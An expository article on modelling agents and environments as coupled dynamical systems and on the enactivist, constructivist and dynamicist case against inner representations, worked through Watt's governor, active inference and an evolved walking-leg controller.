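# Agents and environments as coupled dynamical systems, and the enactivist and constructivist case against inner representations

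## Coupled equations, attractors and the idea of inner representation

In cognitive science, the dynamical approach describes an agent (an animal, a person, a robot) and its environment with two sets of equations that share some of their variables. Behaviour is what the two sets produce together over time. Some cognitive scientists and philosophers who work this way argue that the equations can fully explain much behaviour without an inner picture of the world that the agent consults before acting. Enactivists, who take cognition to be an organism's skilled or self-maintaining activity in its world, draw on the equations for support. Radical constructivists, who hold that a knower builds a workable world of experience and cannot compare it with a world independent of the knower, reach a related conclusion from the theory of knowledge. Critics answer that some of the states in the equations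 are still representations, only in a different form and under another name.

### States, vector fields and attractors

A dynamical system is a set of possible states together with a rule for how the state changes over time. Beer (2003), in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, writes it as a triple: a set of times T, a set of states S, and an operator φ that turns the initial state into the state at time t. This definition is broad enough to include differential equations, cellular automata (grids of cells that change by fixed rules) and Turing machines (the abstract computers used in the theory of computation).

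A state is a list of numbers that determines what happens next. For a clock's pendulum, the angle alone is not enough, because at the bottom of the swing the weight may be moving left or right. Angle and angular velocity together are enough. In *Design for a Brain*, the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1952) turned this into a practical test. The experimenter brings the chosen variables to the same values several times, by different routes, and watches what follows. If the same values lead to different futures, the experimenter has left out a relevant variable and must look for it. Ashby called a set of variables that passes this test "absolute".

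When time is continuous, the rule usually takes the form dx/dt = f(x), where x is the state and f gives its rate of change. Drawn as an arrow at every state, f is a vector field. A cup of coffee in a room at 20 degrees makes a one-variable example. If T is the coffee's temperature and time runs in minutes, a reasonable model is

dT/dt = −0.1 (T − 20).

For coffee at 80 degrees, the arrow points down at 6 degrees a minute. At 40 degrees it still points down, but at 2 degrees a minute, and for iced coffee at 10 degrees it points up. Ashby also drew such pictures from measurements. In one experiment, dogs that had lost a great deal of blood then lived on a standard diet. Each dog's weight and blood haemoglobin, plotted week by week from four starting points, gave four lines across a plane, and the arrows along them made up the system's "field".

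An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that nearby states move towards and then stay in. For the coffee it is 20 degrees. An attractor can also be a cycle, as when the pendulum of a wound clock is pushed slightly too hard and drifts back to its regular swing. A repeller is a state that neighbouring states move away from, such as a cone balanced on its point.

The transient is the period before the system settles. Coffee that starts at 80 degrees cools to about 23 in half an hour, and people drink it while it is still cooling. Much behaviour is also transient, since a reach or a catch is over before the system settles.

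A bifurcation is a change in the number or kind of attractors as a parameter passes a critical value. Press a plastic ruler lightly from both ends and it stays straight; press harder and at some point it buckles to one side or the other. If x is the sideways bulge and a measures how far the pressure exceeds the critical amount, the standard small model is

dx/dt = ax − x³.

When a is negative, the only attractor is at x = 0. When a is positive, x = 0 is a repeller and there are two attractors, at plus and minus the square root of a. The ruler settles at the one on the side it was already leaning toward, so the system's history now has a lasting effect, even though the form of the equation has not changed.

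*The dynamics of perception and action* (2006) maps attractors to stable solutions of a task, repellers to states the agent avoids, and bifurcations to switches from one way of behaving to another.

### Two systems that share variables

To model an agent in its surroundings one needs two such systems. Let x_a be the state of the agent and x_e the state of the environment. In the notation of the computer scientist Herbert Jaeger (Jaeger (2020), in *Exploring the landscapes of "computing"*), the general form is

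dx_a/dt = f_a(x_a, O(x_e))

dx_e/dt = f_e(x_e, C(x_a)).

O(x_e) is what the agent observes of the environment, and C(x_a) is the action or control by which the agent affects it. These shared quantities, called interface variables, usually carry much less information than the full states. For example, an eye receives light only from the front of an object.

A heater with a thermometer, and the room it heats, will do as an example. Let x_e be the room's temperature above the level its owner wants, and x_a the heater's output above its usual level. Suppose that

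dx_a/dt = −x_a − 10x_e

dx_e/dt = −x_e + 10x_a.

Here O(x_e) is the temperature and C(x_a) is the heat. If the thermometer is held at one reading, the heater moves straight to one output and stays there. If the heater is held at one output, the room moves straight to one temperature. When the two are joined, both swing. The room gets too warm, the heater cuts back too far, the room gets too cold, and each full swing is a little more than half the size of the one before. The swinging is a property of the pair, so nobody would find it by taking the heater apart or by studying the room with the heater switched off.

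Write both states as one longer list, x = (x_a, x_e), and the two equations become a single one, dx/dt = F(x), with nothing on the right-hand side except x. Mathematicians call such a system autonomous: it has no outside input, and its arrows stay where they are. The heater's equation taken alone contains the room's temperature, which changes for reasons that x_a does not include. On two occasions the heater may have exactly the same output and then go up on one and down on the other. It fails Ashby's test. A system of this kind is input-driven, or non-autonomous. (The word "autonomous" has a quite different sense among enactivists, who use it of living things that maintain themselves. An organism can be autonomous in their sense and input-driven in the mathematician's.)

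Strictly, an agent has attractors of its own only for a fixed input. Changing the input moves the attractors and can create or destroy them, as changing the pressure does for the ruler. If the environment changes slowly, the agent stays close to its current attractor, and treating the input as fixed does little harm. If both change at similar speeds, the agent may never reach the moving attractor. Jaeger points out that physicists have traditionally isolated the systems they study, so mathematicians worked out attractors and bifurcations mostly for autonomous systems, and the theory of input-driven systems is much younger. One can avoid the difficulty by analysing only the joint system, but that leaves out how the inside of the agent relates to its outside. In 2020 Jaeger judged that research on how attractors and bifurcations within an agent relate to a dynamical model of its environment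 had barely begun.

### From Ashby to Beer

Most of these ideas are already in *Design for a Brain*. Ashby wanted to know how a nervous system that obeys physical law could come to behave adaptively. He argued that a free-living organism and its environment form one absolute system, meaning a set of variables whose future depends only on its present. His main example is a person riding a bicycle. The rider pulls the handlebar, the wheels shift sideways, the rider begins to fall, organs of balance in the ear respond, and muscles push the handlebar back. To get an absolute system, the experimenter has to include the angle of the handlebar, the sideways motion of the wheels and the rider's lean along with the nerves, muscles and joints. If either group is left out, the behaviour becomes unpredictable.

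Ashby further concluded that Pavlov's experiments cut a loop that is nearly always closed in natural life, since the bell makes the dog salivate but the saliva does nothing to the bell. He also concluded that the line between organism and environment is partly a matter of convenience. A sculptor's chisel can count as part of the mechanism that shapes the marble or as part of the material that the nervous system has to control, and a child learning to chew must treat its own tongue as part of the environment, something its teeth have to avoid. Ashby defined survival in the same terms. Every species has essential variables, such as blood pressure, that must stay within limits, and an animal survives as long as its path through the space of states keeps them all within those limits.

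Randall Beer, then at Case Western Reserve University, took up the programme with tools that Ashby had lacked, including computer simulation and evolutionary algorithms that could search for working "nervous systems". These were continuous-time recurrent neural networks (CTRNNs), small networks of model neurons described by differential equations. Beer (1995), in *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction*, models agent and environment as two coupled dynamical systems whose interaction is in general jointly responsible for what the agent does. An agent is adaptively fit to its environment when the trajectories of the coupled system satisfy a given constraint, such as survival (Ashby's example), staying upright or reaching food. None of these constraints requires anything inside the agent to resemble the world. *Action Switching in Brain-Body-Environment Systems*, a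 later chapter that follows Beer's method, still uses Ashby's term when it examines how an agent can switch between several actions within "a single absolute system".

### The view the dynamicists opposed

By the time Beer was writing, the dominant account of the mind was that cognition is computation, in which the brain manipulates symbols that represent things in the world by formal rules, much as a program manipulates data. On this account, a person catching a ball turns the images on the retina into a description of the ball's position and speed, computes where it will land, plans a route there and sends commands to the legs. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, pioneers of artificial intelligence, stated the general claim in 1976 as the physical symbol system hypothesis.

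The philosopher Mark Sprevak gave the name "the received view" to the claim that no physical process counts as a computation unless it has representational content. Another philosopher, Joe Dewhurst, argues for giving up this view. But for anyone who keeps it, an argument that a creature manages without representations is also an argument that its behaviour is not computed.

The mathematics does not settle whether agents have inner representations. If a Turing machine is a dynamical system, then so is a mind that computes over symbols, and the general equations do not limit what f_a may be. Beer came to argue in *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science* that calling something a dynamical system is not yet a scientific theory of it, because the notion rules out too little. The case against representation therefore has to come from analysis of how particular models work.

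### Three tests for a representation

Whether a system contains representations also depends on what the word means. The philosophers Tim van Gelder and William Bechtel disagreed about whether a steam-engine governor contains them. Tonneau suggests that the two were most likely using different conceptions of representation, which would explain why neither could convince the other. From here on, a representation is an inner state that stands in for something else, can be right or wrong about it, and guides behaviour by standing in for it. These are three tests, and a state can pass one and fail another. A printed tide table is outside anybody's head, but it is a clear case of a representation and passes all three.

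The *stand-in test* asks whether the system uses the state in place of the thing, as a sailor reads a tide table instead of going to look at the water. Correlation alone is not enough, since a barometer in an empty house tracks the air pressure but nobody acts on it. Beer's 2003 paper sets two conditions: the state must have a coherent interpretation, and it must play a direct causal role in the system's machinery. Much of the later debate is about whether a state meets both conditions if it correlates with something and has effects, or whether it must have those effects *because* of what it stands for.

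A state passes the *error test* if it can be wrong about something. A misprinted tide table is wrong about the time of high water. A stalled engine has failed but is not wrong about anything, so failure alone is not enough. For a state to be wrong, something must determine what it should match, independently of what causes it on a given occasion. Printers and readers of tide tables settle this by agreement. For animals, philosophers have mostly appealed to natural selection and learning, but whether these can determine what a state should match is disputed.

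In the *absence test*, the question is whether the system can use the state when the thing is not there, as a sailor does when planning next week's crossing at home. Historically, this ability was the strongest reason to believe in inner representations. Behaviourist psychology tried to explain behaviour by present stimuli and past conditioning, and had trouble with creatures that plan, remember and imagine. Philosophers sometimes call tasks that require these abilities "representation-hungry". Beer answers that acting beyond the present stimulus strictly requires only internal state, which physical systems in general have. Coffee stays warm after the stove has gone cold, but nobody thinks its warmth represents the stove. A system therefore passes the absence test only if the trace left by the past guides its behaviour towards the missing thing.

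According to Beer, failing such tests could not refute the hypothesis of representation outright, because the label is "far too malleable". Beer also warns that if "representation" comes to mean any inner state that correlates with something outside, the claim that minds work by representing becomes true of nearly everything and loses its empirical force.

### Who holds what

Dynamicists such as Beer, van Gelder and the developmental psychologist Esther Thelen explain behaviour by the laws under which states of brain, body and surroundings change together, and they doubt that much of it requires inner states of the kind just described. One can take this approach without sharing their doubt. Schöner (2019), who has worked with Thelen, argues that strongly interconnected networks of neurons generate representations in the form of attractor states, and that instabilities of these states underlie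 decisions and sequences of thought.

Enactivism got its name from *The Embodied Mind*, the 1991 book by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch. It is now grouped with embodied, embedded and extended cognition as the "4Es", which Gallagher (2023) surveys in *Embodied and Enactive Approaches to Cognition*. According to *GG-systems and 4E Cognitive Science* (2025), enactivists often use the word "attunement" for how an agent's brain and body fit its environment. Branches of enactivism differ on what this fit consists in.

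Autopoietic enactivists, chiefly Varela, Thompson and the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo, start from autopoiesis, the process by which a living thing continually produces and maintains itself. They argue that because an organism can succeed or fail at this, its surroundings have a significance for it that they would not have in themselves.

The sensorimotor enactivists Kevin O'Regan, a psychologist, and Alva Noë, a philosopher, hold that perceiving is a skill. On their view, seeing that a tomato is round means having a practical grasp of how its appearance would change if the viewer or the tomato moved.

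The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who call their enactivism radical, hold that basic minds, including those involved in human perception, are directed at the world without having content that could be true or false. In their view, such content arises only with public symbols such as language. Their objection to representation is therefore mainly about the error test.

Radical constructivism is the position of the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster, the biologist Humberto Maturana and Ernst von Glasersfeld, who drew heavily on the developmental psychologist Jean Piaget. For von Glasersfeld, knowledge has to be viable, meaning that it gets the knower through experience without collision, and nobody can check whether it also matches a reality beyond experience. Maturana and Varela developed the theory of autopoiesis, to which Jaeger traces both constructivism and enactivism. Maturana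 and Varela presented their view as a middle way between the mind as a mirror of the world and solipsism, the doctrine that nothing exists outside one's own mind. On their account, the organism stays in touch with its surroundings through structural coupling, the history of mutual changes by which the two come to fit each other.

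## The steam-engine governor

The best-known argument against inner representation concerns a steam engine and the governor that regulates its speed, a coupled system simple enough to write out in full. Tim van Gelder made the argument in a 1995 article, *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* Without attributing a mind to the governor, he argued that cognitive science had taken the wrong machine as its model, and that the governor would serve better than the Turing machine as a "landmark for models of cognition".

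### Two ways to hold a speed

In the factories of the industrial revolution, a steam engine turned a heavy flywheel that drove the machines. The flywheel's speed had to stay constant while the workload and boiler pressure varied, and the best way to do this was to adjust a throttle valve that controlled how much steam got through. In the late eighteenth century James Watt automated the valve with a mechanism already used in windmills. A vertical spindle turns with the flywheel and carries two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at the end. When the spindle turns faster, the balls swing outwards and up. A linkage joins the arms to the valve, closing it as they rise and opening it as they fall, so the engine gets less steam when it speeds up and more when it slows down.

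Van Gelder compared this machine with an imaginary one that works like a computer program. It measures the speed of the flywheel and compares it with the desired speed. If the two match, it starts again. If they differ, it measures the steam pressure, calculates how much the pressure has to change and then how far to move the valve, moves the valve, and starts again. Wheeler's *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers* (1993) defended an earlier version of the argument and listed the parts such a machine would need: a speed gauge, a pressure gauge, two calculating devices, something to move the valve, and an executive to keep the steps in order.

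Van Gelder describes four properties of the program as a "mutually interdependent cluster": it uses representations, computes over them, works in a repeated sequence of steps, and consists of sub-units that each do one job and pass messages to each other. He argues that Watt's governor has none of these properties. Wheeler adds that the program's steps have an order but no particular duration, so someone has to make sure that it runs fast enough for its engine, whereas the governor's arms move in the same physical time as the flywheel. Wheeler also notes that the four properties are not equally important. The argument depends on the claim that the governor has no representations, and the absence of the other properties follows from it, because van Gelder defines computation as the manipulation of representations and the sub-units as whatever passes them around.

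### The arms and the engine

Van Gelder's equation for the arms, a simplified version of one that James Clerk Maxwell worked out in 1868, is

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cosθ sinθ − (g/l) sinθ − r dθ/dt.

Here θ is the angle between an arm and the spindle, ω is the speed of the engine in radians per second (a full turn is about 6.3 radians), n is the gear ratio between engine and spindle, g is the acceleration due to gravity and l is the length of an arm. The first term is the effect of the rotation flinging the balls outward, which grows with the square of the speed. The second is the effect of gravity pulling them down, and the third is the effect of friction at the hinges. The state of the arms, like that of a clock's pendulum, is an angle and its rate of change, and their input is ω.

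Suppose that the spindle turns as fast as the engine (n = 1), the arms are half a metre long and g is 9.8 m/s². Hold ω fixed for the moment, a common device for analysing one half of a coupled pair. The arms can rest where the fling and gravity balance, which happens when they hang straight down and also when

cosθ = g / (l n² ω²) = 19.6 / ω².

A cosine cannot be greater than 1, so the second resting place exists only if ω is above about 4.43 radians per second. At 5 radians per second the cosine is 0.784 and the arms settle at about 38 degrees. At 6 they settle at about 57 degrees. Below 4.43 they hang straight down and fall back if lifted.

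The change at 4.43 radians per second is a bifurcation of the same kind as the buckling ruler's. For small angles, the fling and gravity together come to aθ minus a multiple of θ³, where a is (nω)² − g/l. When a turns positive, hanging straight down changes from an attractor into a repeller, and a new attractor appears on each side. Each of the two arms swings out on its own side. Below the bifurcation the angle does not indicate the speed, because the arms hang straight down whether the engine turns at 1 radian per second or 4. Just above it the angle rises steeply with speed, reaching 15 degrees by 4.5 radians per second.

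For the engine, van Gelder gave only a sketch. Its speed changes at a rate that depends on the throttle, and the throttle depends on θ. Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, use a standard textbook form:

I dω/dt = k cosθ − G.

Here I measures how hard it is to change the speed of the flywheel, k is the turning force of the engine with the valve wide open, and G is the load. If the valve sticks, the engine has no attractor, and any surplus of force over load makes the wheel keep speeding up (in a real engine, friction would eventually stop this). Once the arms control the valve, there is an attractor where k cosθ equals G. With a load of 78 per cent of the full force, the engine and governor settle at 5 radians per second, with the arms at 38 degrees. If the owner disconnects some of the machines and the load drops to 54 per cent, they settle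 at 6 radians per second and 57 degrees. The governor therefore lets the speed vary somewhat with the load, but it prevents the engine from running away.

An engine working normally also stays above the bifurcation. In this model, if the load is too great for the arms to rise at all, the engine stalls. The range in which the angle carries no information matters only at start-up and just before a breakdown. That range does not by itself refute the idea that the angle represents the speed, just as a speedometer whose needle sticks below 10 miles an hour is still a speedometer at 30.

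### Does the angle represent the speed?

Van Gelder called this idea "initially quite attractive" but gave four arguments against it, and William Bechtel replied to all four. Both take a representation to be, first of all, a stand-in.

One argument against treating the angle of the governor's arms as a representation of the engine's speed is that correlation between the two is not enough, which nobody disputes. Bechtel (1998), in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, adds that a representation needs a user. In the governor, the valve uses the angle to deal with the speed. Bechtel quotes Allen Newell's definition, on which X designates Y for a process if the process takes X as input and its behaviour then depends on Y. The valve fits this definition, but so does a row of dominoes, where the third takes the fall of the second as its input and falls or stands depending on the first.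 Bechtel's account excludes the dominoes by also requiring that the representation have the function of informing its user. Watt put the arms there so that the valve could respond to the speed, whereas nobody put the second domino there to inform the third.

The next argument is that the arms' angle correlates with the engine's speed only at equilibrium. When the load falls and the engine speeds up from 5 to 6 radians per second, the arms take time to rise. As they pass 45 degrees, an observer who inferred the speed from the angle would get about 5.3, although the engine would already be going faster. The valve responds throughout, and Wheeler stresses that the governor matters most during these unsettled periods. Bechtel replies that anything that represents its own cause may lag behind it, and that a representation may be wrong. In an extreme example from the philosopher Ruth Millikan,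 a radiation alarm that has only ever given false alarms still represents radiation leaks, because its purpose is to signal them.

Once we appeal to the governor's function, we can ask whether its arms can misrepresent. Suppose the belt between engine and spindle slips. The arms sink, the valve opens and the engine races. The arms seem to misrepresent the engine's speed, but they represent the spindle's speed correctly, so whether there is an error depends on which speed the owner wanted to regulate. The equations do not settle the matter either. At equilibrium cosθ equals G/k, so the angle matches the load as reliably as it matches the speed. Bechtel can answer that only the speed moves the arms directly. This is true, but it is a point about causes, and the standard of correctness still comes from Watt and the factory owner, as the radical enactivists Hutto and Myin would expect.

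One of van Gelder's two remaining arguments is that calling something a representation ought to help explain the system, but the usual explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel thinks these explanations do refer to representations, without using the word. Anyone who explains the governor says that the arms rise as the wheel speeds up and that this closes the valve. The governor's three components work by different principles. Steam pressure and resistance set the speed of the wheel, centrifugal force sets the angle of the arms, and a mechanical linkage sets the valve. The speed of a flywheel cannot act on a valve directly, so Watt added the arms to turn it into a form that could.

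Saying that the arm angle stands in for the engine's speed is a good explanation of why the arms are there, but it isn't enough to predict whether they will work. The two equations show that small disturbances die away only if the friction r is greater than 2G/(Iω). If k/I is 2 radians per second squared and the load holds the engine at 5 radians per second, r must be above 0.63 per second. With less friction, the arms overshoot, the valve closes too far, the engine slows too much, and the swings get larger. Engineers ran into perpetual oscillations of this kind as steam engines became more powerful.

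The argument that van Gelder considered deepest is that the angle and the speed determine each other at every moment, and representing is too simple a relation to capture this mutual influence. Wheeler puts the point causally. The angle is both a cause and an effect of the speed, so a one-way causal link cannot define it as a representation. But a driver who keeps to 30 miles an hour by watching the speedometer is in the same situation. The needle affects the speed through the driver's foot, the speed moves the needle, and the needle still represents the speed. Bechtel similarly replies that a state can be coupled to a thing, stand in for it, and help to bring about a response that alters it. A defender of van Gelder can point out that the driver can look away, remember the reading and doubt it, and that the manufacturer's markings settle what the needle should show. These differences are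 real, but none of them concerns mutual influence, so the argument fails as van Gelder stated it. It does establish that "the angle represents the speed" is an incomplete description of the pair.

Van Gelder also argued that the governor does not compute, since its motion is smooth and any division of it into separate operations would be arbitrary. Wheeler considers three replies. The first is that the imaginary program is needlessly complicated, but a simpler program would still measure, compute and act in turn. The second is that the governor is equivalent to a look-up table, a stored list of valve settings for each speed, but consulting a table also takes a series of steps. The third is that the governor is an analog computer, because it turns a speed into a valve setting as a mathematical function turns one number into another. Van Gelder accepts this last description and regards it as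 harmless, since it means only that the governor solves the problem.

This argument succeeds against computation in steps, but it counts against representation only if the four properties must occur together, and Bechtel gives a reason to doubt that they do. In fermentation, biochemists identify separate components, some of which carry information about others. The molecule ADP, for instance, indicates that the cell needs energy. Yet the reactions feed into one another in loops instead of happening one after another. A system can therefore have parts with distinct jobs, and on Bechtel's account representations too, without a sequence of operations.

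### Solving the equation for the speed

The philosopher Anthony Chemero (2000) accepted that one could describe the governor in Bechtel's way and asked what would be gained. Anyone who wants to know how the governor actually regulates the engine turns to the equations, and the equations do not mention representations. In Bechtel (2011), *Representing Time of Day*, the answer comes from Nielsen, who rearranged the arm equation so that it gives the speed:

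ω = (1/n) √[ (d²θ/dt² + (g/l) sinθ + r dθ/dt) / (cosθ sinθ) ].

The arms' angle, its rate of change and its acceleration together determine the engine's speed exactly, with no lag. In the example, with r at 1 per second, when the arms pass 38.4 degrees at a steady half a radian per second, the engine is turning at 5.1 radians per second if they are rising and 4.9 if they are falling. The angle alone would give 5 in both cases. Bechtel concludes that the dynamical equation describes the content of the representation, so the dynamical and representational accounts are not rivals.

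The rearrangement answers van Gelder's complaint about lag, provided that the representation is the motion of the arms and not just their angle. It is a weaker answer to Chemero, because one can rearrange most equations. The one for the cooling coffee gives the temperature of the room as T + 10 dT/dt, but no one would say that the coffee represents the room, because nothing uses it to deal with the room. In the governor, the valve is the user. A person can calculate the exact speed with the help of the other two quantities, but the linkage sets the valve's opening at any moment by the angle alone. When the arms hang straight down, the formula gives zero divided by zero, as one would expect from the bifurcation.

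Haselager and colleagues (2003) objected that the representation helps people understand the governor but that the mechanism itself does not use it. Bechtel replies that a governor is a controller, a part that regulates other parts, which engineers call the plant. To regulate the plant, a controller must be connected to it and have internal states that carry information about conditions there. Those are the two relations that a representation needs, so for Bechtel every controller has representations. In 1998 he had followed philosophers who explain function by selection or design. By 2011 he held that only a controller's present role matters, so one that arose through random genetic drift would have representations too.

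That makes Watt's intentions irrelevant, as the objection required, but it also removes the standard they supplied for when the arms are wrong. Bechtel could say that a controller's states are wrong when acting on them makes regulation fail. But regulation can also fail because a valve sticks or there is too little friction, even when nothing is wrong with the arms. To tell these failures apart, one must already know what the arms' states are supposed to match.

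Bechtel's example of control is a stronger case than the governor. Most organisms keep time with circadian clocks, internal oscillators with a period of roughly 24 hours. In fruit flies, cells copy a gene called *per* into messenger RNA and use it to make a protein, PER. PER enters the cell nucleus and suppresses the gene, so the cells make less PER. As the existing PER breaks down, the gene becomes active again. PER peaks about eight hours after the RNA, and mutations in *per* shorten, lengthen or abolish the daily rhythm. In mammals, a small brain region coordinates such clocks. Animals lose their rhythm when experimenters remove this region and regain it after a transplant.

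If the governor's spindle is disconnected from the engine, the arms drop at once. An animal kept from daylight and changes of temperature still sleeps and wakes at about the right times, and one that has lost sleep tends to wait for its usual hour before making it up. Its internal clock guides behaviour by the time of day even when nothing outside indicates it, so the clock has a claim to pass the absence test, which the governor fails. Light resets the clock, but until it does, an animal moved to another time zone behaves as if it were still in the old one. Bechtel treats the clock as a dynamical system, which is compatible with saying that it represents the time of day.

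### From the governor to the mind

Even if van Gelder is right about the governor, its relevance to cognition still has to be shown. Eliasmith (1997), in *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind*, accepts that the governor has no representations and asks how it is supposed to relate to a human being. It cannot do for dynamicists what the Turing machine did for their opponents. A Turing machine is a mathematical object, and proofs that other formal machines are equivalent to it define a class to which a given system may or may not belong. The governor is a particular physical device, and no theorem establishes which other systems are relevantly similar to it. Connectionists explain cognition by networks of model neurons, but the governor is not a building block of this kind, and van Gelder does not say that it is. That leaves an analogy, which does not establish which properties carry over.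 For example, the governor regulates a quantity that is present all the time, which is not true of planning a journey.

Van Gelder admitted, with the fate of behaviourism in mind, that an approach without representation "may seem doomed", and so allowed that dynamical systems can have their own kinds of representation, including attractors, trajectories and bifurcations. Eliasmith objects that this contradicts the claim that representation and computation go together, and that if so many things can count as representations, it is hard to see why the arm angle does not. Van Gelder can partly answer this, because the original claim was that a device with one of the four properties will "standardly" have the others, which permits exceptions. Van Gelder and Robert Port also distinguished computational models, in which the rules apply to the representations, from dynamical models, in which they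 apply to numerical states, some of which may also represent. *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science* (van Gelder 1998) later proposed that "cognitive agents are dynamical systems" as an open empirical hypothesis, which could be true whether or not the governor has representations.

Eliasmith's complaint that the alternatives are too many to be useful still applies to Hutson (2021), *Representation in Dynamical Systems*, which argues that the governor does represent. Hutson suggests that people resist the idea because all of the machine's interactions are forceful, since the arms push the valve rather than send it a message. On this view, what matters is whether the information can be separated from the particular way the machine carries it. It can, because an engineer could replace the arms with an electrical speed sensor and a motor, and the engine would run as before. But other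 parts could also do the job of the coffee cup's handle or a door hinge. The substitution shows that the arms have a function, but not that their function is to inform.

Hutson's other example comes from the brain. Christine Skarda and Walter Freeman (1987) recorded electrical activity in the olfactory bulb of rabbits, which is the first part of the brain to receive signals from the nose. Before a smell arrived, the activity was chaotic, meaning that it stayed within bounds without ever exactly repeating. When the rabbit sniffed an odour it had learned to recognise, the activity fell into a repeating cycle, with a different one for each odour. Hutson takes each cycle to be an attractor that stands in for a smell. The bulb's state could at least do what the arm angle cannot, because the bulb has several attractors and the smell selects one of them. Whether a cycle represents an odour then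 depends on what other parts of the brain do with it, which recordings from the bulb alone cannot show. Bechtel suggests that dynamicists who say they reject representations may mostly be rejecting one format, sentences and symbols, along with high-order representations such as concepts.

### A governor that minimises its errors

Baltieri and colleagues used the governor to examine active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston that seems to make representations central again. The theory describes an organism as having a generative model, a set of probabilistic assumptions about what causes its sensory input. The organism keeps the difference between predicted and actual input small by revising its estimate or by acting to change the input. The governor, van Gelder's favourite example of a system without representations, should lack such a model if anything does.

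They begin by writing a model of the engine as if from the governor's point of view. The governor "observes" its own arm angle, and two assumptions connect this to a hidden state x of the engine:

θ = x + z

dx/dt = −α (x − θ₀) + w.

The first treats the observed angle as the hidden state plus noise z. The second has the hidden state return at rate α to a fixed angle θ₀, apart from further noise w. Let μ be the governor's estimate of x. With the estimate at rest, the quantity to be made small is, up to a constant,

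F = ½ [ p (θ − μ)² + q α² (μ − θ₀)² ],

where p and q express how much confidence the model places in the observation and in the assumed dynamics. The first squared term is the error in predicting the angle, and the second is the distance between the estimate and the value that the model expects.

There are two ways to reduce F. One is to change μ, which corresponds to perception. The other is to change an action a that affects the angle, which gives

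da/dt = −(∂θ/∂a) p (θ − μ).

Now let α be very large. The second term in F then outweighs the first, and μ moves almost at once to θ₀ and stays there. Next, set p equal to k/I and ∂θ/∂a equal to sin θ₀. The result is

da/dt = −(k/I) sinθ₀ (θ − θ₀).

Close to equilibrium, this is the engine equation given above, with the action a in place of the engine's speed. The governor regulates the engine as an agent would if it were trying to keep its observations of its own arms in line with its expectations.

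The derivation is correct, but it took little to make it work. The governor's confidence p is a property of the engine, so a heavier flywheel lowers it. The slope ∂θ/∂a is set to sin θ₀ because that value makes the equations agree. The estimate never leaves θ₀, so no perception remains in the model. Baltieri and colleagues acknowledge all this, and remark that one might equally treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment.

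Looking for the generative model inside the governor would therefore be, in their words, "a category mistake". The noise terms z and w describe the modeller's uncertainty, and no part of the machine corresponds to them. The model is a representation for an observer, and placing it in the machine is what the physicist E. T. Jaynes called a "mind projection fallacy", mistaking a tool of one's own thinking for an object in the world. They compare the case with two electrons that repel each other. One could say that each electron calculates its distance from the other and then applies the right force, but it is the physicist who does the calculation.

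Their argument also applies to claims about brains. Much of the evidence that brains contain generative models is that data are consistent with such a model. If a steam engine's regulator is also consistent with one, this consistency is weak evidence. They do not conclude that the theory is useless, since the same mathematics connects control theory, cybernetics and statistics and may suggest good models. But the claim that the model is in the brain, and not only in the description of it, needs some other support.

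According to *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022), the governor *is* a model of its environment from the perspective of an external observer, but it does not *have* one. Nervous systems that work by reducing prediction errors may have one, and this could matter for imagining things, thinking about what might have happened and some kinds of voluntary action. The hypothesis that a system has a model is justified if it leads to new, testable predictions that nobody would have made without it. The governor does not meet this standard, because Baltieri and colleagues chose its generative model to reproduce an equation engineers had been using since the nineteenth century, and the model predicts nothing about the engine that the equation did not already predict.

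## A simulated walking leg

Watt designed the governor, and much of the argument about it was about what its arms were for. A computer search, rather than a designer, produced the leg controllers in Beer's 1995 paper, and Beer then had to find out how they worked, much as a biologist would with an animal's nervous system.

The simulated body has a single leg, whose foot is either up or down. The controller can apply a torque forwards or backwards, which swings the leg when the foot is up and pushes the body along when the foot is down. Gallagher and Beer (John Gallagher, the computer scientist, not the Gallagher who surveyed the 4Es) describe a version in *Evolution and Analysis of Dynamical Neural Networks for Agents Integrating Vision, Locomotion* in which the body stops dead whenever the foot lifts. The leg also gives no push once it is more than 30 degrees from its middle position, so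 the agent has to keep bringing it back for another push. In the 1995 experiments, the agent's only sensor measured the angle of the leg.

The controller is a CTRNN with five neurons. One raises and lowers the foot, two produce the opposing torques, and two have no assigned job. Beer used a genetic algorithm to set the connection strengths. It starts with random networks, lets each one drive the leg for a fixed time, and scores it by how far forward the body moves. It then makes slightly altered copies of the better networks and repeats the process for many generations. Beer ran the search with the sensor working, with no sensor, and with a sensor that worked only some of the time.

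### A rhythm that needs the leg

Gallagher (2001), in *Evolution and analysis of non-autonomous neural networks for walking*, uses the term "reflexive pattern generators" for controllers that depend on their sensor. One can analyse them like the governor's arms, by finding the attractors at each of several fixed inputs. When the leg angle is held fixed, the network settles and the stepping stops. Gallagher and Beer explain that feedback from the sensor switches the network between two fixed-point attractors, passing through a range of angles in which the network is multistable, meaning that it has more than one attractor.

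A model with only two variables has the same arrangement. It is much simpler than Beer's networks, but one can work through it by hand:

τ dx/dt = x − x³ + φ

dφ/dt = −x.

Here φ is the angle of the leg in radians, positive when the foot is ahead of the body, and x is the state of the network. When x is positive, the foot is down and the leg sweeps backwards. When x is negative, the foot is up and the leg swings forwards. The constant τ is small, so the network reacts much faster than the leg moves. The first equation is the one for the buckling ruler with a = 1, plus a sideways push of φ.

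If someone clamps the leg vertically, the network has attractors at x = 1 and x = −1 and settles at whichever is closer. If the clamp holds the foot more than 0.385 radians (22 degrees) ahead, the negative attractor has merged with the repeller between the two and vanished, so the network can only push the leg backward. If the foot is more than 22 degrees behind, only the negative attractor is left. The network does not oscillate at any clamped angle.

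If the leg starts with the foot well ahead, the network goes to the positive attractor and the leg sweeps back. It continues past the vertical because the positive attractor still exists. At 22 degrees behind, that attractor vanishes and x jumps to about −1.15. The foot comes up and the leg swings forward until, at 22 degrees ahead, the negative attractor vanishes too. With time in seconds and a very fast network, each sweep takes about 0.8 seconds. If the leg is heavier and moves at half the speed for the same x, each sweep takes 1.6 seconds, with no change to the network.

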